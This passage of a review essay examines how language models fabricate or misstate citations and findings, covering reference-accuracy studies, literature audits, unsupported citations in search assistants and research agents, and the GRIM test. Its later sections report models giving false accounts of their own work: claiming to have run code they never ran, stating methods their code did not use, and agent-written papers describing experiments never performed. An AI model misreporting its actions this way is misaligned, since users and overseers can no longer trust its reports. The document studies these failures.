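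When asked for 15 references at a time, the models got between 0.4% and 8.0% of them completely right. Every model did worst on the author field, getting at most 13.3% correct. The best models got about 40% of titles, years and journals right. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and dropped sharply at the third, which suggests that the models began with the papers they recalled best.

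Accuracy didn't depend noticeably on the citation style. For each field, the error rates of the eight styles were within 4 percentage points of each other, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This test is weaker than it appears because real styles put the fields in different orders, while Chen and colleagues made the models fill in a template that listed the title, authors, venue, year and DOI, presumably in that order every time. The result suggests that naming a style has little effect on what a model recalls, but it doesn't show whether a model recalls more when it writes the title first or the authors first.

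The best model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had the right DOI in 53.5% of references but the right title in only 40.2%, which is strange because a title should be much easier to recall than a string of digits. The checking method may explain the gap. The check started with the DOI, if there was one, so a DOI that belonged to some other real paper may have counted as correct while the title and authors counted as wrong.

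The two studies appear to contradict each other. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 recalled first authors early and didn't learn years, whereas Chen and colleagues found that authors were the worst field and years among the best. Much of this probably comes from the scoring:

- Niimi scored first authors and co-authors separately. Chen and colleagues scored a single author field without stating what counted as correct. If the whole list had to match, their result agrees with Niimi's poor result for co-authors. A model that gets each name right 90% of the time would still get a list of eight names completely right only 43% of the time.
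- Niimi's result for years is a correlation with citation counts, not a level of accuracy. If GPT-4.1 had got 90% of the years right for famous and obscure papers alike, the correlation would also be close to zero.
- Niimi's field results cover only partly wrong references to real papers. Chen and colleagues seem to have scored all references, including those that match no work at all.

The prompts also differed. Niimi asked for "recent" papers and gave 2023 as the example year. All four erroneous references that Niimi examines are dated 2023, although the real papers are from 2020 to 2022, so GPT-4.1 may have copied the example. Niimi's template also put the year before the title, so the model had to generate the year first. In the template of Chen and colleagues, the title came first, and the model could use it to predict the year. This explanation is still only a plausible guess, but running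 one model with both templates would test it.

### Fabrication rates across models

Fabrication rates depend heavily on how a study distinguishes fabricated references from real ones with mistakes. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) compared ten commercial models using 69,557 references they produced in response to requests from four fields. A program searched three databases for the closest match to each reference and scored the match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser's main results count every reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated. A reference with an exact title but the wrong authors and year would score only 60, so this category includes some references to real papers.

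| Model | No match at 80 points | No match at 65 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (OpenAI) | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Haiku 3.5 (Anthropic) | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 49.4% | 18.0% |
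| Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The column for 65 points is probably closer to the truth. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were genuine. At the lower cut-off, 17% of all the references have no match, compared with 42% at the higher one. The worst model's rate is then less than three times the best model's, instead of five times. The lower cut-off still overcounts fabricated references, since 8 of 75 references with scores below 65 also turned out to be real.

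Newer models were not always better. At the lower cut-off, the rate fell from 16.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 9.3% for GPT-5-mini, but it rose from 19.2% for Haiku 3.5 to 22.8% for Haiku 4.5. In both pairs that Naser compared, the larger model did better than the smaller one from the same family.

The differences between fields and between requests fit the frequency argument. At the higher cut-off, 26.6% of references in language processing and AI had no match, against 50.1% in structural engineering, where less work is openly available online. Requests for "recent and influential" papers produced 74.1% unmatched references, against 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" ones, and the share was higher for recent papers in all ten models. Both figures exceed the overall 42%, which also covers other kinds of prompt.

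Naser also found that different models tend to produce the same real papers but rarely the same invented ones. Only 16.5% of the titles that just one model produced matched a real work, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more models produced. One would expect this if real papers recur across the models' training data while each model makes up its own false references.

Invented references sometimes differ in form from real ones. Naser trained a classifier only on the text of the references, using features such as the length of the title and the number of authors. Given one matched and one unmatched reference, the classifier gave the unmatched one the higher risk score 88% of the time. Unmatched references listed fewer authors and used "et al." in 5% of cases, compared with 22% for matched ones. Part of this difference could come from the labels, because a reference with missing authors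 also gets a lower matching score.

Fabrication rates vary widely across other studies. Naser cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, in which 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of 13 models with rates from 14% to 95%. These rates can't be used to measure how fast models are improving, because the studies differ so much in topics, prompts and scoring.

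Some newer models may invent whole references less often. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) report that they never got "ChatGPT 5" to invent a whole reference, although its references consistently had extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs. Their trial was informal, and they don't say how many attempts they made or whether the model could search the web. But Niimi cites a test with 1,000 references in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash still invented papers when given strict conditions.

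A model that finds a paper's record through search can copy the fields instead of recalling them. Niimi tested only recall, as did Chen and colleagues, so their rates shouldn't be applied to an assistant that looks papers up. Naser tested ten models, none of them a flagship from OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies have released stronger models since. The most informative test would be to give a current flagship model the same requests with search on and off, and check every field by hand.

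### Types of error in published papers

Authors may also correct some errors and miss others before references reach print. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 false references from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025. The company GPTZero had found them by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers with an automated tool and checking the results by hand.

| Main error | Number | Example |
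|---|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real engineering journal |
| Real and invented details mixed | 27 | The real co-authors of a 2020 paper with the wrong title, volume and pages |
| Identifier of a different paper | 4 | A working link to a paper with other authors and another title |
| Template left unfilled | 2 | "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
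| Plausible title that doesn't exist | 1 | A paper on the inner workings of GPT-2 by "Nanda, N." |

Most of the references here are completely invented, whereas in Niimi's study partly wrong references outnumbered invented ones by four to one. At least some of the difference comes from how the examples were collected. GPTZero was looking for references that it couldn't trace to any source, so it would rarely have listed a real paper with the wrong page numbers. Authors may also have corrected partly wrong references more often, since the real paper is easy to find.

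Ansari assigned the categories without a second person to check them, and they overlap, since a completely invented reference normally has a plausible title too. Ansari also gave every reference a secondary category, so the reported critical finding that 100% of them combined several kinds of error follows from the method. Next-token training already produces titles that sound right for the field, so the combinations don't need to be explained as layers of deception that exploit the shortcuts reviewers take, which is how Ansari describes them.

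One of the invented references, to a supposed 2022 paper on depth estimation, also appeared in the first version of another preprint, but not in later versions. Ansari suggests that a model learned the entry from that preprint and reproduced it. The NeurIPS authors could also have copied it from the preprint's reference list. Either way, the false reference was already in the literature, where people and models can copy it as they would a real one.

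Bienz and colleagues compared papers from 2021, before ChatGPT, with papers from 2025 at the same four conferences on high-performance computing. They searched for every reference with a program that used no AI, checked the unmatched ones by hand and ignored minor misspellings. They found no untraceable or reworded titles in 2021, but 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. They also found 46 references in 2025 whose listed authors were mostly wrong, and none in 2021. People made mistakes in references long before language models, but mistakes of these kinds seem to have been very rare.

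### Measured counts and inferred AI use

A search can show that a reference matches no known work, but not who or what wrote the reference. The large audits of the literature therefore measure how many references have no match and use other evidence to infer the role of AI.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers dated from 2020 to August 2025 and came from preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers searched for each title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some references had always failed such searches because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases, and their share was stable until late 2022. The researchers treat that share as a baseline and count only the excess as hallucinated.

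By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science and law. It grew fastest from mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections would contain 146,932 hallucinated references from 2025. This figure is a statistical excess projected from August to the end of the year, not a count of individual fakes. Most of the estimate for August comes from PubMed Central, where they checked only a 10% sample.

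The extra missing references were spread over many papers, and few papers had mostly false references. The extra ones were also more common in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use. Across subfields of arXiv, the correlation between estimated AI use and the hallucination rate was 0.44. Together with the timing, this makes AI the most likely main cause, though with a correlation of that size, other causes may also have contributed.

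The author names in these invented references fit the idea that a model fills fields with whatever is common in its training data. They were 22% less likely than names in real references to match any known researcher. Those that did match belonged to people with about 69% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references.

The second large audit covers biomedicine. *Fabricated citations*, a letter that Maxim Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, examined 2,471,758 papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection, dated from January 2023 to February 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), 1 paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023. This rose to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. ThePrint gives the total as 4,046 fabricated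 references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch prints 4,406, probably with two digits swapped.)

Topaz's team flagged about 1 reference in 24,000, far fewer than the roughly 1 in 370 that Zhao and colleagues estimate for August 2025, even though both teams examined PubMed Central. Topaz's figure is an average that includes 2023, when fabrication was rarer, but this can't explain a 65-fold gap. The selection of references probably matters more. The Lancet audit kept only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that the database assigns to real articles, and an invented reference will often have none. Practical Neurology reports that the team also estimated how many of the flagged references were really false (precision), but not how many false ones it had missed (recall). The audit therefore supports the steep rise better than it supports the total.

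The Lancet team could not determine the cause. According to Practical Neurology, the possibilities they named were paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of papers), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI. Some of the publicity was less cautious. *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, one of the universities involved, attributes the shift to AI.

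A third estimate relies more on human checking. Naddaf and Quill report that *Nature* and a company called Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed that 65 of these contained at least one invalid reference. In another 22, all the flagged references matched genuine publications, and the remaining 13 were unclear. If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 contain an invalid reference. The real number could well be higher, because nobody hand-checked a few hundred other screened publications that showed some risk.

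Direct evidence of AI use is much harder to get. None of the papers that Bienz and colleagues examined acknowledged using AI for references, although all four conferences required authors to disclose AI use. The clearest trace they found was a link ending in "utm_source=chatgpt.com", in a reference to a real work.

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, discovered that a dentistry article had cited him for work he didn't recognise. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author of the article told *Nature* that the corrupted reference had been suggested by a language model and had slipped in during drafting.

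Peer review removes few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained references that could not be found, and 85.3% of those references were still there. Some false references also now have their own entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The audit accepts a reference as valid if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so it would eventually accept a false reference that enough people copied.

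### Court filings

Language models imitate legal citations in much the same way. A citation to an American case gives the names of the parties, the volume and abbreviated title of a series of law reports, the first page, the court and the year. For example, "Harwell v. Messina, 412 F.3d 881 (7th Cir. 2005)" is a made-up case in the correct format. As with a journal reference, a model can easily produce something plausible for each part but has trouble recalling the exact details. The volume and page identify a specific document, as a DOI does, so a reader who looks up an invented case will often find a page of an unrelated real case.

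Bienz and colleagues mention an early, widely reported legal brief, drafted with the help of a language model, that cited nonexistent judicial opinions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that such errors are more common in legal filings than in science because law lacks comparable ways to check for them. This seems doubtful for case citations, since lawyers can look up published cases and opposing lawyers have a strong reason to do so.

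Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI tools. It grows when judges notice false citations and write about them, so it can't be used to work out what share of all filings contain one. An audit like that of Zhao and colleagues would need a large sample of filings from before and after 2022, including those nobody challenged.

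## Real sources that do not support the sentence

A citation can fail even when the cited paper is real. Suppose the paper by Harwell and Messina did exist, and a model wrote "Shallow northern lakes bury 41 grams of carbon per square metre per year (Harwell and Messina, 2016)." The reference would still have to give the paper's details correctly, and the paper would have to support the sentence. If the citation is also meant to show where the figure of 41 grams came from, the model must have used the paper in writing the sentence.

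Each of these properties can hold while the next one fails:

- The paper exists, but the reference dates it to 2011.
- The reference is correct in every detail, but the paper measured how much carbon such lakes release, not how much they bury.
- The paper does report a burial rate of 41 grams, but the model produced the figure from memory and a program found the paper afterwards.

The order of these properties isn't strict. A reference with the wrong year may still lead to a paper that supports the sentence, and a model can draw on a paper and misreport it. A good library catalogue is enough to check that a work exists and that its details are right, but somebody has to read the source to check whether it supports the sentence, and experiment on the model to check whether it used the source.

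A sentence can be false even if the cited page supports it, because the page may be unreliable. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) therefore also scores the credibility of the supporting pages. For health information, *When fluency outpaces provenance* also addresses whether a source is adequate for the reader's intended use, which depends on things like the study's design and the patients it covered.

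### What search adds

Many assistants now search for documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It has four steps:

1. The system turns the user's request into a search query.
2. A search engine returns documents. If the system has its own collection, it has usually split the texts into short chunks and represented each chunk as a list of numbers, as *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes. It can then pick the chunks whose numbers are closest to those of the query.
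3. The system puts the retrieved text into the prompt along with the request, and the model writes an answer.
4. The model, or a separate program, attaches links to the retrieved documents.

The model still predicts one token at a time, but each probability now also depends on the retrieved text. If that text contains "41 grams", 41 becomes a much more likely continuation than it would be from memory alone. But the model may not take the figure from the text, because the weights that would have produced an answer without search still influence its output. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the reasons it is hard to make a model rely only on retrieved documents.

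When a model uses search, the source it cites usually exists, because the link comes from the search results. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* summarises an early test of medical answers in which four of five models produced many invalid web addresses. The fifth, which searched first, did not have this problem. The details of the reference should also be right if the model copies them.

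A source found by a search engine may not support the sentence that cites it, because the engine selects text by topic. A paper about carbon release from shallow northern lakes closely matches a query about carbon burial in those lakes, but it would be the wrong paper to cite for a claim about burial.

### Reference details with search on

Models can get the details of a reference wrong even when they can search. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search on, the title and first author of each of 931 papers. They asked for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a file format that labels each field of a reference. Overall, 83.6% of the fields were correct, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field.

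The second figure sounds worse than it is because most of the errors were omissions. Of all fields, 10.1% were missing, 1.8% were invented, and 1.0% came from another paper or the wrong version. An entry that lacks only the issue number counts as imperfect. Only 14 of the 1,372 entries with an error had three or more fields from a wrong source, so the models seldom confused one paper with another.

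When only the first author's surname had to match, 90.7% of entries passed, but requiring every surname to match lowered this to 79.6%. This fits the suggestion that Niimi disagreed with Chen and colleagues about authors partly because they scored author names differently.

The models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy on page numbers fell from 93.2% to 41.4%, although the models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that a model often finds the right paper and then reconstructs the record from memory. They say they couldn't observe this directly because the companies' interfaces don't show whether the model copied a field.

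One of the paper's checks suggests that limited search coverage also causes errors. GPT-5's knowledge cutoff is October 2024, so it should have no memory of AI papers from 2025 or 2026. Its accuracy still dropped from 59.7% for the 2025 papers to 34.6% for the 2026 ones, presumably because search engines had indexed fewer of the newest papers. Gemini got 83.4% of fields right for recent papers, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude, which also suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the search tool.

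The most effective remedy in the study was to look up each paper in bibliographic databases and have the model revise its entry to match the official record. This raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. When GPT-5 and Claude had to search, look up the record and write the entry in a single step, they introduced errors into 4.8% of those fields.

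### Support in medical and legal answers

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues describe SourceCheckup, a program they built to compare each statement in an answer with the sources cited for it. They tested seven models on 800 medical questions, which gave 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. With GPT-4o and web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

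If a typical answer had several statements, the last two figures imply that unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported, but about half of GPT-4o's answers were.

Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, checked the claims in medical answers from GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 against the cited articles, using seven different instructions about citation format. GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4o, and the two had similar hallucination rates. The instruction strongly affected both citation validity and the hallucination rate, so the results of an audit that uses a single prompt may depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

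Whether a source supports a claim is also harder to judge than whether the source exists. To test the labels in their training data, Jin and colleagues had three people with biomedical training rate 100 pairs of claims and articles, then discuss their disagreements and agree on a label. The raters' individual labels matched the agreed ones in 73, 75 and 78 cases, even though there were only three categories (support, contradiction or neither). One difficulty is that a source may support only part of a claim. One claim in the benchmark data lists four treatments as effective for post-traumatic stress, but its source covers only two of them. The benchmark's label was neutral and the model's verdict was partial agreement, and both seem defensible. Differences of a few percentage points between audits therefore mean very little.

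Legal publishers advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination, and in 2023 LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Retrieval did help, since GPT-4 without such tools hallucinated more often. The 17% and 33% figures cover all hallucinations, so they aren't comparable with the medical rates of unsupported statements. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch than an invented one, because a lawyer has to read the judgment to notice the problem.

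### Support in research agents

A deep research agent is a system that searches repeatedly and writes a long report with citations. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems, some of them research agents and some simpler search assistants, and reported the results as of August 2025. For each answer they made two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources support it. Two of their measures are

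$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\text{citations whose source supports the statement}}{\text{all citations}},$$

$$\text{unsupported share} = \frac{\text{relevant statements that no listed source supports}}{\text{all relevant statements}}.$$

| System | Citation accuracy | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research (OpenAI) | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research (You.com) | 72.3% | 74.6% |
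| Copilot Think Deeper (Microsoft) | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research (Google) | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The two GPT-5 rows differ from each other more than most rows for different companies do, which suggests that the surrounding system matters at least as much as the model. The simpler search assistants often listed a source that supported the claim but cited a different one, so a reader who clicked on the link would wrongly conclude that the claim is unsupported.

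There is some reason to doubt the exact figures. GPT-5 was the default judge of support, and it also powered the best-scoring system. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with human judgments on 100 pairs. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. The results for Perplexity are also hard to reconcile. Its answers had about six citations each, of which three or four were accurate, but almost none of its relevant statements had a supporting source. Both could be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements the judge had classed as irrelevant to the question.

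### Citations attached after the fact

A citation can support a sentence without having played any part in producing it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a page containing that fact. It may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have produced "Berlin" from memory and then picked a page that matched, and the output would be the same either way.

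Some systems produce unfaithful citations by design. They write the answer first and then search for documents to cite, so the documents can't have influenced the answer. Others retrieve documents, write an answer without citations and then run a second search to find sources for it. Citations are more likely to be faithful when the model writes them along with the answer, but they aren't always.

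Wallat and colleagues tested a system of this last kind, Command R+, which Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited a passage for, such as "Emperor penguin", added only that phrase to a different passage, and asked the question again. The added phrase asserts nothing, so it gives the model no good reason to cite that passage.

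The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was chosen at random. The share rose to 57% for passages the model had rated relevant but not cited, and to 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, but that figure is a share of planted test cases, not of the citations in ordinary answers. The experiment shows that the model attaches citations partly by matching words. It is weaker evidence that the answers came from memory. The passage that supported the phrase would usually still have been in the prompt, so the model could have used it and then added an unnecessary citation.

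A more direct test would be to alter the fact in the cited document. If somebody changed 41 to 14 in Harwell and Messina's paper, and the model still wrote 41 with the same citation, the figure must have come from somewhere else. Wallat and colleagues say that any faithful citation should pass this test, but they didn't run it.

Any paper that confirms the burial rate will serve a reader who wants to check it, whether or not the system used that paper to write its answer. Use matters more when the reader can't easily judge support, as with a long court judgment, and relies on the system having worked from the document. The search method also matters, because a system that looks for pages agreeing with an answer it has already written can find one for many false claims.

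### How often human authors miscite

People attached real sources to the wrong claims long before language models existed. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that reference numbers in medical texts "may be no more than the trappings of credibility".

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations against their sources. A quotation here is any passage that attributes a claim to a source, whether or not it uses the source's words. The paper estimates that 16.9% of quotations were wrong in some way and 8.0% were seriously wrong. In one serious error, a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome cited a source that never mentioned the condition. In a minor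 one, an article referred to 42 patients where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not improved measurably since the 1980s.

The error rate depends on whether one counts references or quotations. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) put the total error rate at 25.4%. Many of the older studies reported only the number of references, although authors often cite the same reference several times. When the 2025 review estimated the missing numbers of quotations, the error rate for the studies from the 2015 review fell to 17.0%.

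GPT-4o's rate of unsupported statements, 30%, is well above the error rate in articles by doctors, especially their 8.0% rate of serious errors. But the human figures come mostly from peer-reviewed articles, and the audits used different standards. The most accurate research agent in the 2025 audit got 21% of its citations wrong, which is fairly close to the total human error rate, although GPT-5 was used to grade its own output.

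The fairest comparison would use the same checker on human and model writing. Jin and colleagues took a step towards this by running their checker on recent clinical practice guidelines as well as on model answers. It flagged a number of statements as unsupported by their cited sources. A manual check of 100 flagged cases confirmed that a significant proportion were real errors, many of them about the effects of treatments.

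The objection is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks only machines miscite. It also bears on how models learn to cite, because if about one in six quotations in the medical literature is wrong, models train on many wrong ones.

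## The form of a reported finding

A citation refers to somebody else's work, while a reported finding refers to events the author claims to have brought about or observed, such as people filling in a questionnaire. Like citations, reported findings follow scholarly conventions. A report of a comparison usually gives the population, the sample size, the groups, the size of the effect, a measure of uncertainty and the method. The report below follows these conventions, although nobody ran the trial.

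> We randomly assigned 40 adults with insomnia to evening light therapy or a waiting list, with 20 in each group. After eight weeks, the therapy group rated their sleep higher on a seven-point scale (mean 4.60 against 3.47; difference 1.13 points, 95% CI 0.30 to 1.96, p = 0.009).

The confidence interval (CI) is a range of true differences that would fit the data reasonably well. The p-value is the probability of observing a difference at least this large if the therapy had no effect.

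| Words | What should lie behind them | What a writer could predict without a trial |
|---|---|---|
| "We randomly assigned" | Somebody formed the groups by chance | Nearly everything, since many trial reports begin this way |
| "40 adults with insomnia" | People the researchers recruited | A condition that suits the treatment, and a modest round number |
| "a waiting list" | A group that went untreated for eight weeks | One of a few usual comparisons |
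| "higher" | The direction of the difference | A good guess, since published trials tend to favour the treatment |
| "4.60 against 3.47" | Forty answers | Two values between 1 and 7, but not the digits |
| "1.13 points" | The same answers | Everything, by subtraction |
| "95% CI 0.30 to 1.96" | How much the answers varied | The label and the midpoint, but not the width |
| "p = 0.009" | The same variation | Everything, since it follows from the interval and the group sizes |

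A model could therefore invent two means and the width of an interval and calculate the other results from them. The p-value above matches the interval.

### An impossible mean

A mean of 3.47 is nevertheless impossible if 20 people each give a whole-number answer. Their answers must add up to a whole number, but 3.47 × 20 = 69.4. The nearest possible totals, 69 and 70, give means of 3.45 and 3.50. Brown and Heathers (2016) described this check in *The GRIM test* and used it to find numerous anomalies in psychology papers. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

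With 20 answers, only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so somebody who picked the decimals at random would fail the test 80% of the time. With 100 or more answers, every two-decimal mean is possible and the test can't detect anything. The test can also flag honest work. If one person in the waiting-list group had skipped the question, 19 answers adding up to 66 would give a mean of 3.47, and the author's only mistake would be not reporting the missing answer.

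Inconsistent statistics are also common in human writing. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that used a program called statcheck to check about 250,000 p-values from psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. So a failed check is poor evidence that a model wrote the text. A model with a calculator can also make up 20 answers and report their mean correctly, so passing the check is poor evidence that the study took place.

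An invented dataset gives readers more to check than an invented summary does. In 2023 Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare had GPT-4 make up patient records that favoured one type of eye surgery over another. Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu examined the individual records at *Nature*'s request and found that many patients' names didn't match their recorded sex, measurements before and after surgery were uncorrelated, and too many ages ended in 7 or 8. A current model could probably avoid all three flaws by writing a short simulation program, so they are mainly of historical interest.

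### Statistics in model-assisted essays

Statistical claims also appear in ordinary arguments, usually without details of the method. In an experiment reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had no access to a model, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini as they liked. About half of the 55 used it heavily, which broadly meant that the model wrote at least 40% of the text.

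The heavy users' essays contained more statistical arguments and appeals to expert opinion than those of people who wrote without a model, who relied more on personal experience. The heavy users also used pronouns about half as often, which fits a move away from first-person argument.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may already have differed from the others. GPT-4o labelled the types of argument. The paper's text also attributes this result to the essays about self-driving cars, although the caption and test statistics fit the essays about happiness.

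The result concerns the type of argument and does not show whether the statistics were true. But the type of argument affects what a reader would have to check. A writer who says that a pay rise made them happier is reporting their own experience, while a percentage about income and happiness refers to someone else's survey. A model without search can only supply that percentage from memory.

### Acts that did not take place

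A statement of method can also describe something that never happened. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often wrote that it had run Python code when it had no tool for running code. In one conversation it wrote that it had used a MacBook Pro. People who report a calculated figure often say how they calculated it, so a sentence about running code is a likely continuation whether or not any code ran.

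In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such claims in answers to 436 textbook problems. In their main test, models had to write a program, which the researchers' system ran to get the answer. They confirmed ten cases in which a model falsely reported running code. Eight came from ClimateGPT, a specialised climate model, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B. They found none in the strongest models, but they searched only for suspicious wording in the responses, so they may have missed some.

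GPT-5.5, a strong model, produced a milder mismatch. One problem asked about pollution spreading on an overcast night and required Turner's coefficients. GPT-5.5 wrote that it had used them, but its code used Briggs's. The researchers could identify the error only because they had the code, since the explanation alone would have looked compliant.

Tests that grade only the final answer easily miss reports of program runs that never happened. Ran and colleagues re-examined an older test, AtmosSci-Bench, where models in one condition were told to run Python. Some of the recorded solutions described runs that apparently never took place, and the test had graded them as ordinary calculation errors.

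False descriptions can also accompany correct numbers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a session in which Claude Fable 5 helped prepare the paper itself. The model presented accurate tables from the result files but misdescribed the purpose of a script and wrongly said that the study lacked one of its test instruments. The author noticed because the model's account of the design was inconsistent. This single case does not show how often such errors occur.

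### Results in papers written by agents

Some agents now run experiments and write complete papers about them. An early example was the AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation of the system by Beel and colleagues, in which 5 of 12 experiments failed and 4 of the 7 resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Nine agents each wrote a follow-up to each of 15 scientific papers, along directions that scientists had proposed. The agents had no time limit, and their instructions required every number to trace back to the logs. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they described work that was never done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the papers that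 passed, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

A paper failed if it missed a single criterion, so the 114 that failed weren't necessarily worthless. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 469 failures among 2,376 individual verdicts, or about 20%. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which had written 15 of the papers. When they had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers, it passed 12 where GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, so the overall pass rate clearly depends on the judge. OpenAI's agents still did best in the regrade, so bias in the first judge probably doesn't explain their lead.

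The same re-analysis compared individual statements with the agents' files:

| In the paper | In the agent's files |
|---|---|
| Training for 400 epochs (passes through the data) | 320 epochs |
| Ten runs with different random seeds | Nine runs |
| A relative error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the baseline method |
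| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of the 53 results without proper support, 47 appeared in the agent's files as something else, and 6 appeared nowhere. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimated that the first group made up 81% of unsupported results. They conclude that the typical failure is misattribution, where an agent does the work but reports a real number as the wrong result. This would be much like citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

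The 81% is weaker evidence for misattribution than it seems, because the files contain so many numbers. To test their method, Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported values to create deliberately wrong numbers, and about 88% of these also matched something in the files. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported results, one might expect roughly 47 to match something by chance. Reporting the baseline's fidelity as the proposed method's does look like misattribution, but the match between an overhead multiplier and a timing could easily be a coincidence. We therefore can't tell from the matches how many of the 53 results the agents made up.

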